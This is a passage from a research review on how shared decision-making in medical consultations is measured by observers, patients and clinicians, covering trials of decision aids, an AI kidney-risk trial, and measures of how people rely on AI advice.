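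More responses wouldn't help if CollaboRATE's questions measure overall satisfaction instead of shared decision-making. In data from American veterans' hospitals, CollaboRATE scores correlated at 0.81 with outpatients' overall satisfaction. That is much higher than the 0.53 between CollaboRATE and the SDM-Q-9 in the Dutch hospitals, although the samples differ. Patients also answered the three questions so similarly that one of the Forum's reviewers wondered whether patients saw any difference between the questions. Paying clinicians by their CollaboRATE scores might therefore mostly reward them for being liked.

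The Forum's reviewers still rated the measure's validity as moderate overall, and a 2019 Forum memo listed it among the measures recommended for endorsement. However, in *CollaboRATE Shared Decision Making Score* (2021), the American College of Physicians declined to support the measure for comparing group practices because its validity was uncertain. The College objected that patients might give lower ratings when they disagree with the physician about treatment. A clinician who rightly refuses to prescribe an antibiotic could therefore score lower. The College also objected that the data came only from surgery. That objection is hard to understand, since the Californian responses came from both primary and specialty care.

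Medicare already collects patients' reports of shared decision-making on a large scale, using a different questionnaire. Since 2021, Medicare has required its accountable care organizations, which are groups of doctors and hospitals that share responsibility for their patients' care, to report the results (CMS, *CAHPS for MIPS Survey*). The questions on shared decision-making are about events, such as whether the clinician, when discussing a medicine, asked what the patient thought was best. Another section covers how well clinicians communicate.

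In the 2024 survey, these organizations averaged 94.0 out of 100 for communication and 62.3 for shared decision-making, according to Bassett's *CAHPS for MIPS* (2026), a report from a health network in New York State. Shared decision-making had the second-lowest average of the survey's ten areas. Its average has hardly changed since 2022, when it was 61.0 (Bassett's *CAHPS for MIPS*, 2024), and 2023, when it was 61.6 (Bassett's report for that year).

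The gap of more than 30 points is some of the best evidence that factual questions give lower results, because both scores come from the same survey of the same organizations' patients. Part of the gap may come from the answer scales, since answering that a doctor "usually" listens still gives most of the marks, while answering "no" to a factual question gives none. The two scores also don't always move together. Bassett's communication score dropped from 92.0 to 85.1 between 2022 and 2023 and then recovered to 93.1, while its shared decision-making score went from 51.3 to 50.8 and then to 54.9.

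## The same consultations judged by observers, patients and clinicians

Observers' scores and patients' ratings mostly come from different consultations, so differences between clinics could explain some of the gap between them. A few research teams have ruled this out by collecting both for the same visits, along with the clinician's own rating on the SDM-Q-Doc, and found just as large a gap.

Evong, Chorney and colleagues filmed 117 visits to a Canadian hospital by parents whose children, all under six, might need ear tubes or surgery to remove their tonsils or adenoids (*Perceptions and observations of shared decision making during pediatric otolaryngology surgical consultations*, 2019). Baghus, Giroldi and colleagues recorded 98 consultations by 20 Dutch residents, doctors training to become general practitioners (*Shared decision-making performance of general practice residents*, 2024).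 Osse, Gontijo-Santos Lima and colleagues recorded consultations about stress urinary incontinence (leaking urine when coughing or exercising) at five hospitals in Canada, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands (*Shared Decision-Making (SDM) for Female SUI*, 2025). De Mik, Stubenrouch and colleagues included a small Dutch study of vascular surgery in their review (*Systematic review of shared decision-making in surgery*, 2018).

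| Consultations | Observers (OPTION) | Patients or parents (SDM-Q-9) | Clinicians (SDM-Q-Doc) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's ear, nose and throat surgery | 29 | 85 | 80 |
| General practice residents | 19 | 73 | 57 |
| Urinary incontinence | 42 | 87 | 82 |
| Vascular surgery | 31 | 93 | 84 |

All the figures are out of 100. The children's surgery score is converted from a median of 14 out of 48 on OPTION-12. The vascular study also used OPTION-12, and the other two studies used OPTION-5. The table mixes means and medians, but in every row patients' scores are highest, clinicians' are a little lower and observers' are far below both.

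Much of this gap could come from the scales. A patient who ticks "agree" for all nine SDM-Q-9 statements produces a score of 80, while a clinician who makes a minimal effort on every OPTION-5 item gets 25. The difference between the two averages is therefore a poor measure of how far patients and observers disagree. Checking whether they give their higher scores to the same consultations is more useful.

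### Whether the ratings rise and fall together

Patients' ratings were at most weakly correlated with observers' scores in all three studies that compared them consultation by consultation. In the children's surgery visits, the correlation was 0.08, which could easily be due to chance, and the sample of 117 makes a true correlation above 0.3 unlikely. Among the residents' patients, it was 0.21, so observers' scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in patients' ratings.

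Osse and colleagues estimated that patients' SDM-Q-9 scores were 0.7 points higher for every ten extra points on OPTION-5 (95% confidence interval −0.9 to 2.2). The two invented cholesterol consultations described earlier were 50 points apart on OPTION-5. If this relationship held over that range, patients would rate the better one only 3 or 4 points higher, or about 11 at the upper end of the interval.

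Careless scoring by the observers is an unlikely reason, because the intraclass correlations between raters were 0.92, 0.87 and 0.82 in the three studies. A ceiling effect explains some of it in the incontinence clinics, where a quarter of the women gave scores of 95 or more and had almost no room to rate a better consultation higher. But the ratings by the residents' patients were well spread out, with a standard deviation of 27 points, and still hardly correlated with the observers' scores.

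Clinicians' own ratings followed the observers' ratings more closely in two of the studies. The correlation was 0.51 for the residents, and in the incontinence clinics ten more OPTION-5 points went with 4.8 more points on the SDM-Q-Doc (2.4 to 7.3). In the children's surgery visits, the correlation was only 0.11. One possible reason is that the residents had studied shared decision-making and knew it was the subject of the research, while the surgeons had no training in it and didn't fully know what the study was about. There were also only three surgeons, so their habits in filling in forms could have had a large effect.

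Even the residents greatly overrated themselves by the observers' standard. They seem to have had some idea which consultations went better, but not how much they had left out. Driever, Stiggelbout and Brand asked in the title of a 2022 paper, *Do consultants do what they say they do?* Osse and colleagues, who include Brand, answer that physicians can't accurately assess their own style of decision-making. The physicians in their own study weren't very consistent either. Those who thought the patient had decided gave themselves almost the same SDM-Q-Doc scores as those who thought the decision was shared, with medians of 82 and 80.

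Patients' and clinicians' scores for the same consultation don't agree closely, although their averages are similar. In the incontinence clinics, the two differed by less than 4 points on average, but the gap for a single consultation could be around 30 points in either direction.

### Who patients think decided

In one comparison by de Mik and colleagues, surgeons described the decision as shared more often than patients did (43.6% of cases versus 29.3%), which seems to contradict the table. These percentages come from two studies that used the Control Preference Scale, on which people say whether the patient, the doctor, or both together made the decision. The review lists 204 surgeons, but its table of studies shows 18, so the 204 must be ratings of individual patients' decisions.

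The contradiction comes mostly from the question patients are asked. A patient who doesn't tick "together" may think she made the decision herself, not that she was left out. Across the 22 surgical studies that used some version of the scale, about 36% of ratings described the decision as shared, 34% as the patient's and 25% as the surgeon's. De Mik and colleagues suggest that some patients felt they had decided because the surgeon asked whether they agreed with the proposed operation. If so, signing a consent form can make patients feel they made a decision when they only agreed to one. The reviewers don't conclude whether surgeons and patients really differ, because so few studies asked both.

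Patients' answers to this question are somewhat related to observers' scores of the recordings. In the incontinence study, 63% of the women said they had decided after the physician informed them, 29% said they had shared the decision and 8% said the physician had decided. Observers' scores averaged 44 when the woman thought she had decided, 39 when she thought the decision was shared and 32 when she thought the physician had decided. Oddly, the consultations that women considered shared did not score highest.

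A physician who sets out the options well and takes up what the woman says may leave her feeling that the decision was hers. She would then not describe it as shared, so a researcher relying on her answer would underrate the better conversation. The word "shared" may also mean different things in different countries. Nine of the 20 British women described their decision as shared, compared with 12 of the 58 Dutch women, yet observers scored the British consultations about 15 points lower than the Dutch.

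### Explanations for the gap

One explanation, from Baghus and colleagues, is that the patients may not have known their preferences mattered, since the residents hardly ever raised the subject. Observers gave the residents an average of 0.7 out of 4 for drawing attention to the options, while patients gave them 3.6 out of 5 for telling them there were different options. A patient who heard only "or we could leave it" may count that as being told.

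This can't be the whole explanation. In 106 of the 117 children's surgery visits, the surgeon made at least some attempt to say there was more than one way to deal with the problem, and in 113 the surgeon explained pros and cons, usually to a good standard. Most of these parents knew of an alternative, yet their ratings were about 56 points above the observers' scores.

Patients who don't know they have options don't always report much shared decision-making. In *Shared decision making in consultations for hypertension*, a qualitative study in general practice, many patients didn't realise they had choices about treatment, including having none. These patients described little shared decision-making and saw the clinician as the main decision-maker. The researchers who observed their consultations also saw little sharing. A patient talking freely can say that the doctor just put her on a treatment,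 which is hard to convey by agreeing or disagreeing with nine statements.

A halo effect has better support, mainly from the experiment with animated consultations, in which viewers credited the doctor with something he hadn't done. The paired studies are compatible with a halo effect but don't isolate it. In the incontinence clinics, the women's median satisfaction with their consultations was 10 out of 10, and only four gave a score below 8. Scores this similar make it impossible to check whether the more satisfied patients also reported more sharing, and Osse and colleagues didn't try.

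If the halo came from each surgeon's personality, popular surgeons should get higher scores than others. In *The 9-Item Shared Decision Making Questionnaire Does Not Discriminate Between Surgeons*, Reese, Wanstreet and colleagues (2021) found no differences in scores between surgeons in questionnaires from 233 patients who had agreed to ear, nose or throat surgery. That fits general goodwill towards surgeons, or a ceiling effect, better than a personal halo. However, some surgeons had as few as five questionnaires, so the comparison could easily have missed moderate differences.

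Gratitude is a plausible source of that goodwill, especially just after a visit in which someone has agreed to help, but none of the paired studies measured it. Gratitude alone would presumably raise every rating by about the same amount, yet the residents' patients gave 4.4 out of 5 for help in understanding the information and 3.3 for thoroughly weighing the options together. The residents also rated themselves high on helping patients understand and low on weighing the options, so the patients were responding at least partly to what happened in the visit, even if they rated it generously.

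Patients gave much lower ratings in a survey of people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. In *Enhancing patient involvement through shared decision-making*, patients recalling a recent consultation had a median SDM-Q-9 score of 58, compared with 78 for health professionals on their version of the questionnaire. About 30% of the patients disagreed that their doctor had explained the pros and cons of treatment or helped them understand the information. The professionals were describing other consultations, so both groups may have been right. It would be worth testing whether answering away from the clinic contributed to the patients' lower ratings.

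Observers may also miss part of what patients experience. Some researchers have criticised OPTION for ignoring gestures and expressions. De Mik and colleagues doubt that this explains the low scores, because another checklist that includes gestures and expressions gave only 39 out of 100 when applied to video. In the small experiment at a cancer centre, raters who could see the clinician gave lower scores than those who could only hear.

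A better argument is that patients rate their whole experience, while observers rate only the clinician's efforts in one recording. The women in the incontinence study had already tried pelvic floor exercises without enough success. They knew that option from experience and may have arrived more or less decided on surgery. If the physician then said little about exercises, an observer would give a lower score, even though the patient had no reason to mind. It is unclear how much of the gap this explains, because none of the studies recorded what patients already knew or had decided before the consultation.

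The large difference in averages is probably mostly due to generous answer scales and a general good impression. The weak correlations are harder to explain this way. They suggest that the two instruments measure largely different things, one the clinician's conduct and the other how the visit felt.

### Which measure to believe

A recording is better evidence of what the clinician did than the patient's account, but the patient knows better how the visit felt. If observers give a consultation 20 and the patient gives it 80, the patient was probably content with a clinician who left out most of the steps. The patient may still have made a real decision, but neither score can establish that.

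Another way to choose a measure is to see which one goes with better results for patients. A 2015 review found that patients who perceived shared decision-making tended to have better affective and cognitive outcomes, meaning how they felt and thought about the decision. It found a lack of evidence linking any measure of sharing to patients' behaviour or health.

This is only weak evidence in favour of patients' reports, because the same person usually rates both the consultation and the outcome. A patient who likes her doctor may report more sharing and more satisfaction, so the two will be correlated even if sharing had no effect. The correlation between an observer's score and the patient's outcome rating isn't inflated in this way.

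Feeling sure about a decision isn't good evidence that it was shared, because a patient who has heard of only one treatment has little to be unsure about. In the 258 Canadian family practice consultations that Becerra-Perez and colleagues studied, patients averaged a low 12 out of 100 on a scale of decisional conflict, yet observers heard little patient involvement. Patients with more decisional conflict did regret their decisions more.

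Patients who are more satisfied with a consultation may also regret their decision more later. De Mik and colleagues describe a study in Hong Kong in which observers scored consultations with women who were choosing between breast cancer operations. Where surgeons gave clear and unbiased information, women were less satisfied with the consultation but regretted the decision less. Where surgeons set up a framework for sharing the decision, women were more satisfied but regretted it more. This is one observational study, and the second result would disappoint advocates of sharing, but it is a reason not to treat a patient's satisfaction at the end of the visit as proof of a good decision.

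Evidence on health outcomes doesn't show whether observers' scores or patients' ratings are the better measure. A review of 16 studies of type 2 diabetes found no association between shared decision-making and blood sugar control in its pooled results. None of the 32 surgical studies tested how observers' scores and patients' ratings each relate to outcomes. Comparing the two measures this way would require recording a large number of consultations, collecting both measures and following the same patients for a year or more.

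It is also debatable whether health is the right test. *The impact of patient participation in health decisions within medical encounters* (2016), another review of outcomes, acknowledges compelling moral arguments for involving patients. If a woman with a worn knee has a right to know that exercise is an option, a checklist that detects whether anyone told her is useful even if telling her makes no difference to her knee.

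### Too many instruments and no agreed standard

*The quality of instruments to assess the process of shared decision making* (Hoffman, Lawday and colleagues, 2026) found 105 instruments in 127 studies. Sixty-one of the instruments had appeared since the previous review in 2018, and 35 of those were translations or revisions of older ones. Most of the new instruments are questionnaires for patients.

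The reviewers graded the evidence for each instrument on several properties, and no instrument had consistently good evidence on all of them. Results were best for internal consistency (whether answers to different items rise and fall together), with 72% positive where researchers had evaluated it. For content validity (whether the items are relevant, complete and understandable), 54% of results were negative or unknown, as were 58% for test-retest reliability (whether people give similar answers on a second occasion).

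This combination is a problem because a halo effect also makes answers rise and fall together. A patient who ticks "strongly agree" nine times because she likes her doctor raises the internal consistency. Checks of content validity should reveal problems with wording, which occur even in well-known questionnaires. Osse and colleagues noticed that some patients and physicians read the SDM-Q statement that "a decision needs to be made" as meaning that they had to decide, which probably lowered their scores.

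Hoffman and colleagues want international agreement on which instruments to develop further, as a step towards a core set that all studies would use. COMET Initiative's *Development of an international core outcome set* describes a related project on what studies should measure about the effects of shared decision-making. The project was due to run from June 2025 to September 2026 and builds on an earlier set for rheumatology. That set included patients' knowledge of the options, whether the chosen option fits their values, their satisfaction with the process and any negative consequences.

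Patients, clinicians and researchers are to choose the new set through several rounds of an online survey, followed by consensus meetings. An agreed set would make trials easier to compare, and it would be useful to measure whether a decision fits the patient's values, which neither OPTION nor the SDM-Q-9 does. But the project concerns the results of shared decision-making, so researchers would still have to agree on how to tell whether decisions were shared.

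## Trials of decision aids and training

Training clinicians to share decisions or supplying a decision aid typically raises observers' scores by 10 to 15 points out of 100. Patients' ratings usually change much less. Decision aids also leave patients better informed and probably help more of them choose what fits their values. It is unclear how much of that benefit comes from the changes in conversation that observers score.

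### How far the scores rise

*Shared decision-making in renal cell carcinoma* (Bresser, 2026), a doctoral thesis that contains the largest review of OPTION scores, reports an average OPTION-12 score of 38.4 after an intervention and 25.1 without one. The average OPTION-5 scores were 47.7 after an intervention and 31.8 without one.

The differences of about 13 and 16 points may not equal the effect of the interventions. The reviewers pooled all the groups that had an intervention and compared them with all the groups that didn't. Many of the groups without an intervention came from studies that didn't test one, so the two averages cover partly different clinics, illnesses and decisions.

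Suppose three observational studies each find an average score of 15, and a trial finds 30 in its control group and 35 in its intervention group. The intervention added 5 points, but the four groups without an intervention average about 19, so comparing that average with 35 suggests a gain of 16. The real distortion could be smaller or go the other way. Still, researchers planning a trial probably look for clinics with a clear choice to discuss and clinicians willing to discuss it, which could raise scores even in the control group.

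Ubbink and colleagues avoided this problem by pooling the differences measured within each of seven studies of general practitioners, so a practice that started with high scores couldn't inflate the result. The average gain was 11.7 points (95% confidence interval 7.5 to 16.0), or about 6 of the 48 marks on OPTION-12.

This is a better estimate, but the seven studies were a mixed group. One compared remote consultations with face-to-face ones, which was not really an attempt to improve sharing, and in another the doctors chose when to use the decision aid. Leaving out both studies made little difference to the estimate. The gains also varied a lot between studies, so a practice that pays for a training course can't count on a 12-point gain.

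Scores are still modest after an intervention. An average of 38.4 on OPTION-12 is about 1.5 marks per item, between a perfunctory attempt and baseline skill. Publicity alone may achieve even less. Bresser cites research that found no increase in shared decision-making after a national campaign began in the Netherlands in 2021.

### A page about antibiotics

Most sore throats, ear infections and cases of bronchitis clear up without antibiotics, which help slightly but can cause diarrhoea or a rash. Bakhit, Del Mar and colleagues (2018), in *Shared decision making and antibiotic benefit-harm conversations*, recorded 36 consultations about these illnesses with 13 Australian general practitioners. Some of the doctors had received a 15-minute training video and, for each illness, a laminated page setting out the options. They could use the pages when they thought it appropriate, and did so in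 15 of the consultations.

Those 15 averaged 38.8 on OPTION-12, compared with 22.7 for the other 21, a difference of 16 points (confidence interval 9.4 to 22.7).

The topics the doctors raised differed even more. They mentioned a harm of antibiotics in all 15 consultations with a decision aid and in only 1 of the 21 without. They brought up antibiotic resistance in 10 of the 15 and in none of the 21. One doctor with an aid explained that, out of 100 children with an ear infection, 84 would be better in three days without antibiotics and another five would be better with them.

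Nobody randomised the use of the aids, so part of the 16 points may reflect differences between the doctors or the patients. A doctor who likes explaining things is more likely to use an aid, perhaps especially with a patient who seems interested. The raters could also hear when a doctor was using an aid, which may have led them to give higher scores. This seems unlikely to account for all of the difference in mentioning harms, though.

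The doctors made little effort, even with an aid, to ask how involved the patient wanted to be or to say that it was time to decide. Across all 36 consultations, the average marks for these were 0.1 and 0.3 out of 4, respectively. Even if every one of those marks came from the 15 consultations with an aid, both averages there would be below the mark for a perfunctory attempt.

The 25 patients who filled in a questionnaire gave similar CollaboRATE ratings with and without an aid, averaging 3.7 and 3.9 out of 5 respectively. Only nine had seen an aid, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. However, patients who had almost never heard about harms felt very involved.

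### Shoulder pain before and after

Patients' ratings did rise in a Danish study of subacromial pain syndrome, a common kind of shoulder pain with no clearly superior treatment. Bengtsen, Rathleff and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of a Decision Aid on Perceptions of Shared Decision-Making*, observed 18 first consultations, most with physiotherapists, then introduced a decision aid and observed 16 more.

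| Measure | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| OPTION-12 (0 to 48, mean) | 10.5 | 22.7 |
| SDM-Q-9 (0 to 45, mean) | 22.2 | 30.6 |
| CollaboRATE (0 to 9, median) | 5 | 6.5 |

On a scale from 0 to 100, the observers' average score rose from 22 to 47 and the patients' average SDM-Q-9 score rose from 49 to 68. The 25-point gain in the observers' scores is about twice the average in general practice.

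Some of that gain may be due to the study's design. The observers came from the team that developed the aid, and they scored the consultations in person, so they knew when the practitioner was using it. The practitioners also knew the aim of the study. Only four of the nine practitioners took part in both phases, so the change of practitioners could also have affected the scores.

The patients answered online two weeks after the visit, which may partly explain why their ratings without the aid were lower than in most studies. The lower ratings left more room for improvement. Patients' SDM-Q-9 ratings correlated closely with the observers' scores, at 0.87 and 0.89 in the two phases. That is about as well as two trained observers agree with each other, whereas the larger paired studies found only weak correlations between patients and observers. CollaboRATE did not correlate significantly with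 either measure. The study had only 34 consultations, so it needs repeating to confirm that patients and observers can agree this closely.

Bengtsen and colleagues also discuss a randomised trial of an online aid on which they partly modelled their own. The aid made no difference to informed choice or decisional conflict among people on a waiting list who were considering shoulder surgery. The researchers attributed this mainly to when and how patients received the aid. That is plausible, since patients already waiting for a surgeon may have largely made up their minds.

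### What patients gain from decision aids

The evidence that aids inform patients is much stronger. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review by Cochrane, which pools medical evidence, covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. Patients with an aid scored 11.9 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests (95% confidence interval 10.6 to 13.2). They were also almost twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. Cochrane rates the certainty of both results as high.

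In 21 of the trials, patients with a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely (1.44 to 2.13) to make a choice that matched their informed values. If 40 out of 100 patients would make such a choice without an aid, about 70 would with one. The certainty of this result is moderate. Part of the gain may be better knowledge, because a match counts only if the patient's values are informed.

Fewer patients left the decision to the clinician when they used an aid (risk ratio 0.72). If 20 out of 100 would do so without an aid, about 14 would with one. Aids made no difference to regret, a finding Cochrane also considers highly certain.

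We don't know whether patients end up with the health they wanted. *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare* (Jordan, 2024) reports that none of the trials measured health outcomes linked to patients' preferences, and that there wasn't enough evidence on whether patients stuck to their choice. Measuring such an outcome for the woman with the worn knee would mean checking a year later whether she can climb her stairs, as well as whether she understood the operation.

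### Efforts to change clinicians

Cochrane's *A review of activities to help healthcare professionals share decisions about care* (2018) covers 87 studies published up to June 2017. Some interventions targeted clinicians, for example through training or reminders. Others gave patients a decision aid or a list of questions to ask, and some targeted both groups.

The table shows the effects compared with usual care, with 95% confidence intervals. Each effect is a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Reviewers use this measure to combine studies that used different scales.

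| Who received the intervention | Observers' scores | Patients' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0.54 (−0.13 to 1.22) | 0.32 (0.16 to 0.48) |
| Clinicians | 0.70 (0.21 to 1.19) | 0.03 (−0.15 to 0.20) |
| Both | 1.10 (0.42 to 1.79) | 0.13 (−0.02 to 0.28) |

OPTION scores within a study often have a standard deviation of 12 to 15 points, so an effect of 0.70 standard deviations is about 8 to 10 points, similar to the gain among general practitioners. Training clinicians had an effect close to zero on patients' ratings, although those studies included 5,772 patients, enough to detect quite a small improvement.

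Ceiling effects in the patients' questionnaires may explain part of this. Patients may also not notice the behaviours that training adds. The columns come from partly different studies, so the contrast between observers and patients is less secure than if both had judged the same consultations.

Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as low or very low, and concludes that it is uncertain whether any of these interventions work. Many studies didn't keep the intervention away from the control group. If clinicians in that group picked up some of the training from colleagues, the true effects would be larger than the measured ones. Poor reporting could bias the results in either direction.

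### An AI risk score for transplant patients

An AI model can estimate a risk from the patient's own records, while a printed aid has to give averages. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* tested whether such an estimate leads to more conversations. The trial randomised 76 people in Germany whose transplanted kidneys were working poorly. For half of them, the doctor could see in the electronic record an estimate of how likely the patient was to lose the kidney within a year.

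Over the next 12 months, 14 of the 36 patients in the AI group (39%) and 16 of the 40 in the control group (40%) recalled talking with their transplant doctor about their options if the kidney failed, which include dialysis, another transplant and palliative care. CollaboRATE ratings didn't improve either.

The reason was probably that most of the doctors rarely looked at the estimate. One reported always using it, and the others reported using it in at most 30% of visits. They said that the estimate had no immediate consequence for treatment, that they lacked time, and that it was in a separate tab with no alert. Poor predictions are a less likely explanation, since given one patient who went on to lose the kidney and one who didn't, the model assigned the higher risk to the right patient about 92% of the time, although only ten patients lost a kidney.

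The trial was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Its planners had expected only 10% to 15% of the control group to have this conversation. The actual results are compatible with a rise or fall of about 20 percentage points.

The tool estimated when a kidney may fail. That can help a doctor decide when to talk with a patient, but it doesn't help the patient choose between dialysis and another transplant, so the tool wasn't really a decision aid. The result is a reason to doubt that adding a risk score to the record will change conversations. It doesn't show what an AI tool that compares the options with the patient could do.

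### Better decisions or better marks

Training programmes teach many of the steps that observers score. A surgeon who learns on a course to say that there is a choice to make and that both options are reasonable will get a higher OPTION score, even if she then books the operation she had already planned.

Decision aids can raise scores unevenly in a similar way. *Visual decision aids to support communication and shared decision-making* reports an average OPTION-5 score of 46 across 35 recorded consultations in kidney and osteoarthritis care. Clinicians averaged 2.6 out of 4 for raising the options but 1.2 for offering to help the patient become informed and think through the options. The study had no comparison group, so the aids may not have caused this pattern, but a sheet that lists the options makes it easier to mention them.

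Some of the extra marks are for information patients need. In the antibiotic consultations, patients couldn't weigh a side effect the doctor hadn't mentioned unless they already knew about it. These interventions can also change treatment. Bakhit and colleagues cite a review in which efforts to share decisions about respiratory infections reduced antibiotic prescribing from 47% to 29%. Fewer prescriptions help slow resistance, but a persuasive doctor could achieve the same reduction without asking patients anything.

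The main difficulty is that evidence on conversations and evidence on choices mostly come from different trials. Bresser notes that many studies of interventions measure knowledge, decisional conflict or satisfaction without checking whether the consultation changed. Conversely, neither the antibiotic study nor the shoulder study tested whether the treatment fitted the patient's values. A patient who reads a decision aid at home may make a better choice even if her doctor talks as before.

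To separate these effects, researchers would have to randomise clinicians to training, record their consultations and independently assess what patients know and want. If OPTION scores rose but treatments didn't match patients' values any better, the training would mostly have taught clinicians what to say.

Only one study of training in the 2018 review measured regret, and it found that patients of trained clinicians regretted their decisions slightly more (a standardised difference of 0.29). That may be a bad sign, but patients who know what they turned down also have more to regret, so the result doesn't settle whether training helps patients. Training may have slightly improved patients' mental quality of life (0.28), again in a single study.

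### Whether the gains last

There is little evidence on how long the improvements last. Ubbink and colleagues note that the studies of general practitioners didn't investigate long-term effects. In four studies of doctors who already had some training, the median score was 26.4, compared with 16 for untrained doctors, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. One of the four had an average score of 62.8, based on 17 consultations the researchers deliberately selected.

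Some studies of training measure attitudes rather than behaviour. In *A Brief Web-Based Person-Centered Care Group Training Program*, a small randomised trial in Spain, primary care professionals had more favourable attitudes to shared decision-making after two online sessions. Since clinicians tend to overrate how often they share decisions, improved attitudes are weak evidence that their patients will hear about more options.

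According to Bresser, fewer than half of newly developed decision aids are used in practice after the research that introduced them. The reasons include outdated content, lack of money and support, and clinicians' other priorities.

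## Experiments on people who receive AI advice

A recording of a consultation can't show what the patient would have chosen without the clinician's recommendation. In experiments on AI advice, researchers can address this by asking people for an answer before and after they see the advice. They can also make some of the advice wrong and see who follows it. These experiments mostly use questions with a known right answer, such as a diagnosis, and the people who receive the advice are usually doctors or members of the public, not patients choosing their own treatment.

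### Answer, advice, answer

In one experimental design, a doctor might read a description of a rash, write down a diagnosis, then see the AI's diagnosis and either keep or change the first answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces this design to older research on advice between people, in which a "judge" gets advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it.

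The simplest measure to calculate is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI's advice. It measures influence poorly because it includes cases in which the person already had the same answer. The switch fraction leaves those cases out because it is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer.

When the answers are numbers, researchers can use the weight of advice to measure how far someone moves:

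weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 40%, the AI estimates 80% and the doctor settles on 70%, the doctor has moved 30 of the 40 percentage points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. Averages can be ambiguous, because a group averages 0.5 if everyone moves halfway or if half the people adopt the advice and the rest ignore it.

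In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates that, unlike these measures, take account of whether the advice was right. Relative AI reliance is how often people adopt the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the advice is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, so the ideal is 100% on both rates.

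### Two readers with the same agreement rate

An invented example shows how much information the agreement rate can leave out. Two readers each judge the same 100 scans as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI that is right about 90 of them. Each reader's first answer differs from the advice in 25 cases. The AI is right in 18 of those and wrong in 7. Because there are only two possible answers, the reader's first answer is right in those 7 cases.

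Reader A switches to the AI's answer in all 18 cases where it is right and in 2 of the 7 where it is wrong. Reader B switches in 14 of the 18 cases where the AI is right and in 6 of the 7 where it is wrong.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI | 95% | 95% |
| Switch fraction | 20 of 25 (80%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Adopts right advice after a wrong first answer | 18 of 18 (100%) | 14 of 18 (78%) |
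| Keeps a right first answer against wrong advice | 5 of 7 (71%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| Final answers that are right | 95 | 87 |

In the other 75 cases, the reader and the AI agree from the start, and they are right in 72 and wrong in 3. Without advice, each reader would have got 79 right. The advice helped both, but A did better than the AI alone and B did worse. A hospital that tracked only agreement or switching couldn't tell the two readers apart.

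Adding a person's two reliance rates is a quick check of whether they can distinguish right advice from wrong. The rates would add up to 100% for someone who switched equally often whether the advice was right or wrong. A's rates add up to 171% and B's to 92%, so B would have done slightly better by choosing at random which 20 answers to change.

Following wrong advice can be reasonable, though. The AI is right in most of the disagreements, so a reader who can't tell which cases it gets wrong should always follow it. That reader would get 90 cases right, more than B, despite a self-reliance rate of 0.

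Researchers also calculate "over-reliance" in different ways. Reader A's final answer matches the AI's in 5 of the 10 cases where the AI is wrong, or 50%. But in 3 of those 5, A had made the same mistake independently. A gave up only 2 of the 7 answers that were initially right in these cases, or 29%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) divides the number of right answers given up by all initial disagreements, which gives 2 of 25, or 8%. Two experiments that report different rates of over-reliance may therefore have observed the same behaviour.

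Their review covers 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance with objective measures. Thirteen reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance, the failure to use right advice. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Raees and Papangelis conclude that the field has not settled on a common set of measures. (Readers who want to use the formulas in their appendix should note that it prints the weight of advice upside down, which would turn the 0.75 above into 1.33.)

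### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in earlier research. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet in many experiments, most of their mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much. Reader B's results show the same contradiction. B would have done better by always following the AI, but made 6 mistakes by following it and only 4 by rejecting it.

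Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well the person picks the cases in which to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability that the person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. Then they compare four scores:

- the baseline, R₀, which is the better of the AI alone and the person alone;
- the benchmark, R, which is the best score anyone could get by choosing between the two answers case by case with the information available;
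- the restricted benchmark, Rₘ, which is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as this person does;
- the person's actual score, B.

The gap between R and B then splits into two parts, each measured as a share of what a perfect chooser could gain over the baseline:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

In the example, the baseline is 90, the AI's own score. A perfect chooser would follow the AI only in the 18 disagreements where it is right, and would score 97. The ideal reliance level is 18 of 25, or 72%. Both readers switched to the AI's answer in 20 of the 25, or 80%, so both over-rely a little. The best possible score with 20 switches is 95, so the reliance loss for both readers is (97 − 95) / (97 − 90), or 0.29.

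A and B differ only in discrimination loss. A's is 0, because nobody who switched 20 times could have done better. B's is (95 − 87) / 7, or 1.14, so B lost more by choosing cases poorly than a perfect chooser could have gained. B needs a way to recognise when the AI is likely to be wrong, and telling B to trust the AI less would not help much.

The benchmark is 97 only if a perfect chooser could always tell who was right. A real scan may not contain enough information for that, in which case the benchmark would be lower. Guo and colleagues had the same difficulty with real data, so they calculated a generous upper limit and a more cautious lower one. Their conclusions held with both.

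They reanalysed three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People with the advice did better than either the AI or people alone. Explaining the advice didn't improve their results further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but showed that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it in the wrong cases.

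Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have done barely better than the AI alone. An experiment like this can show whether people accept good advice, but it can hardly show whether they improve on it.

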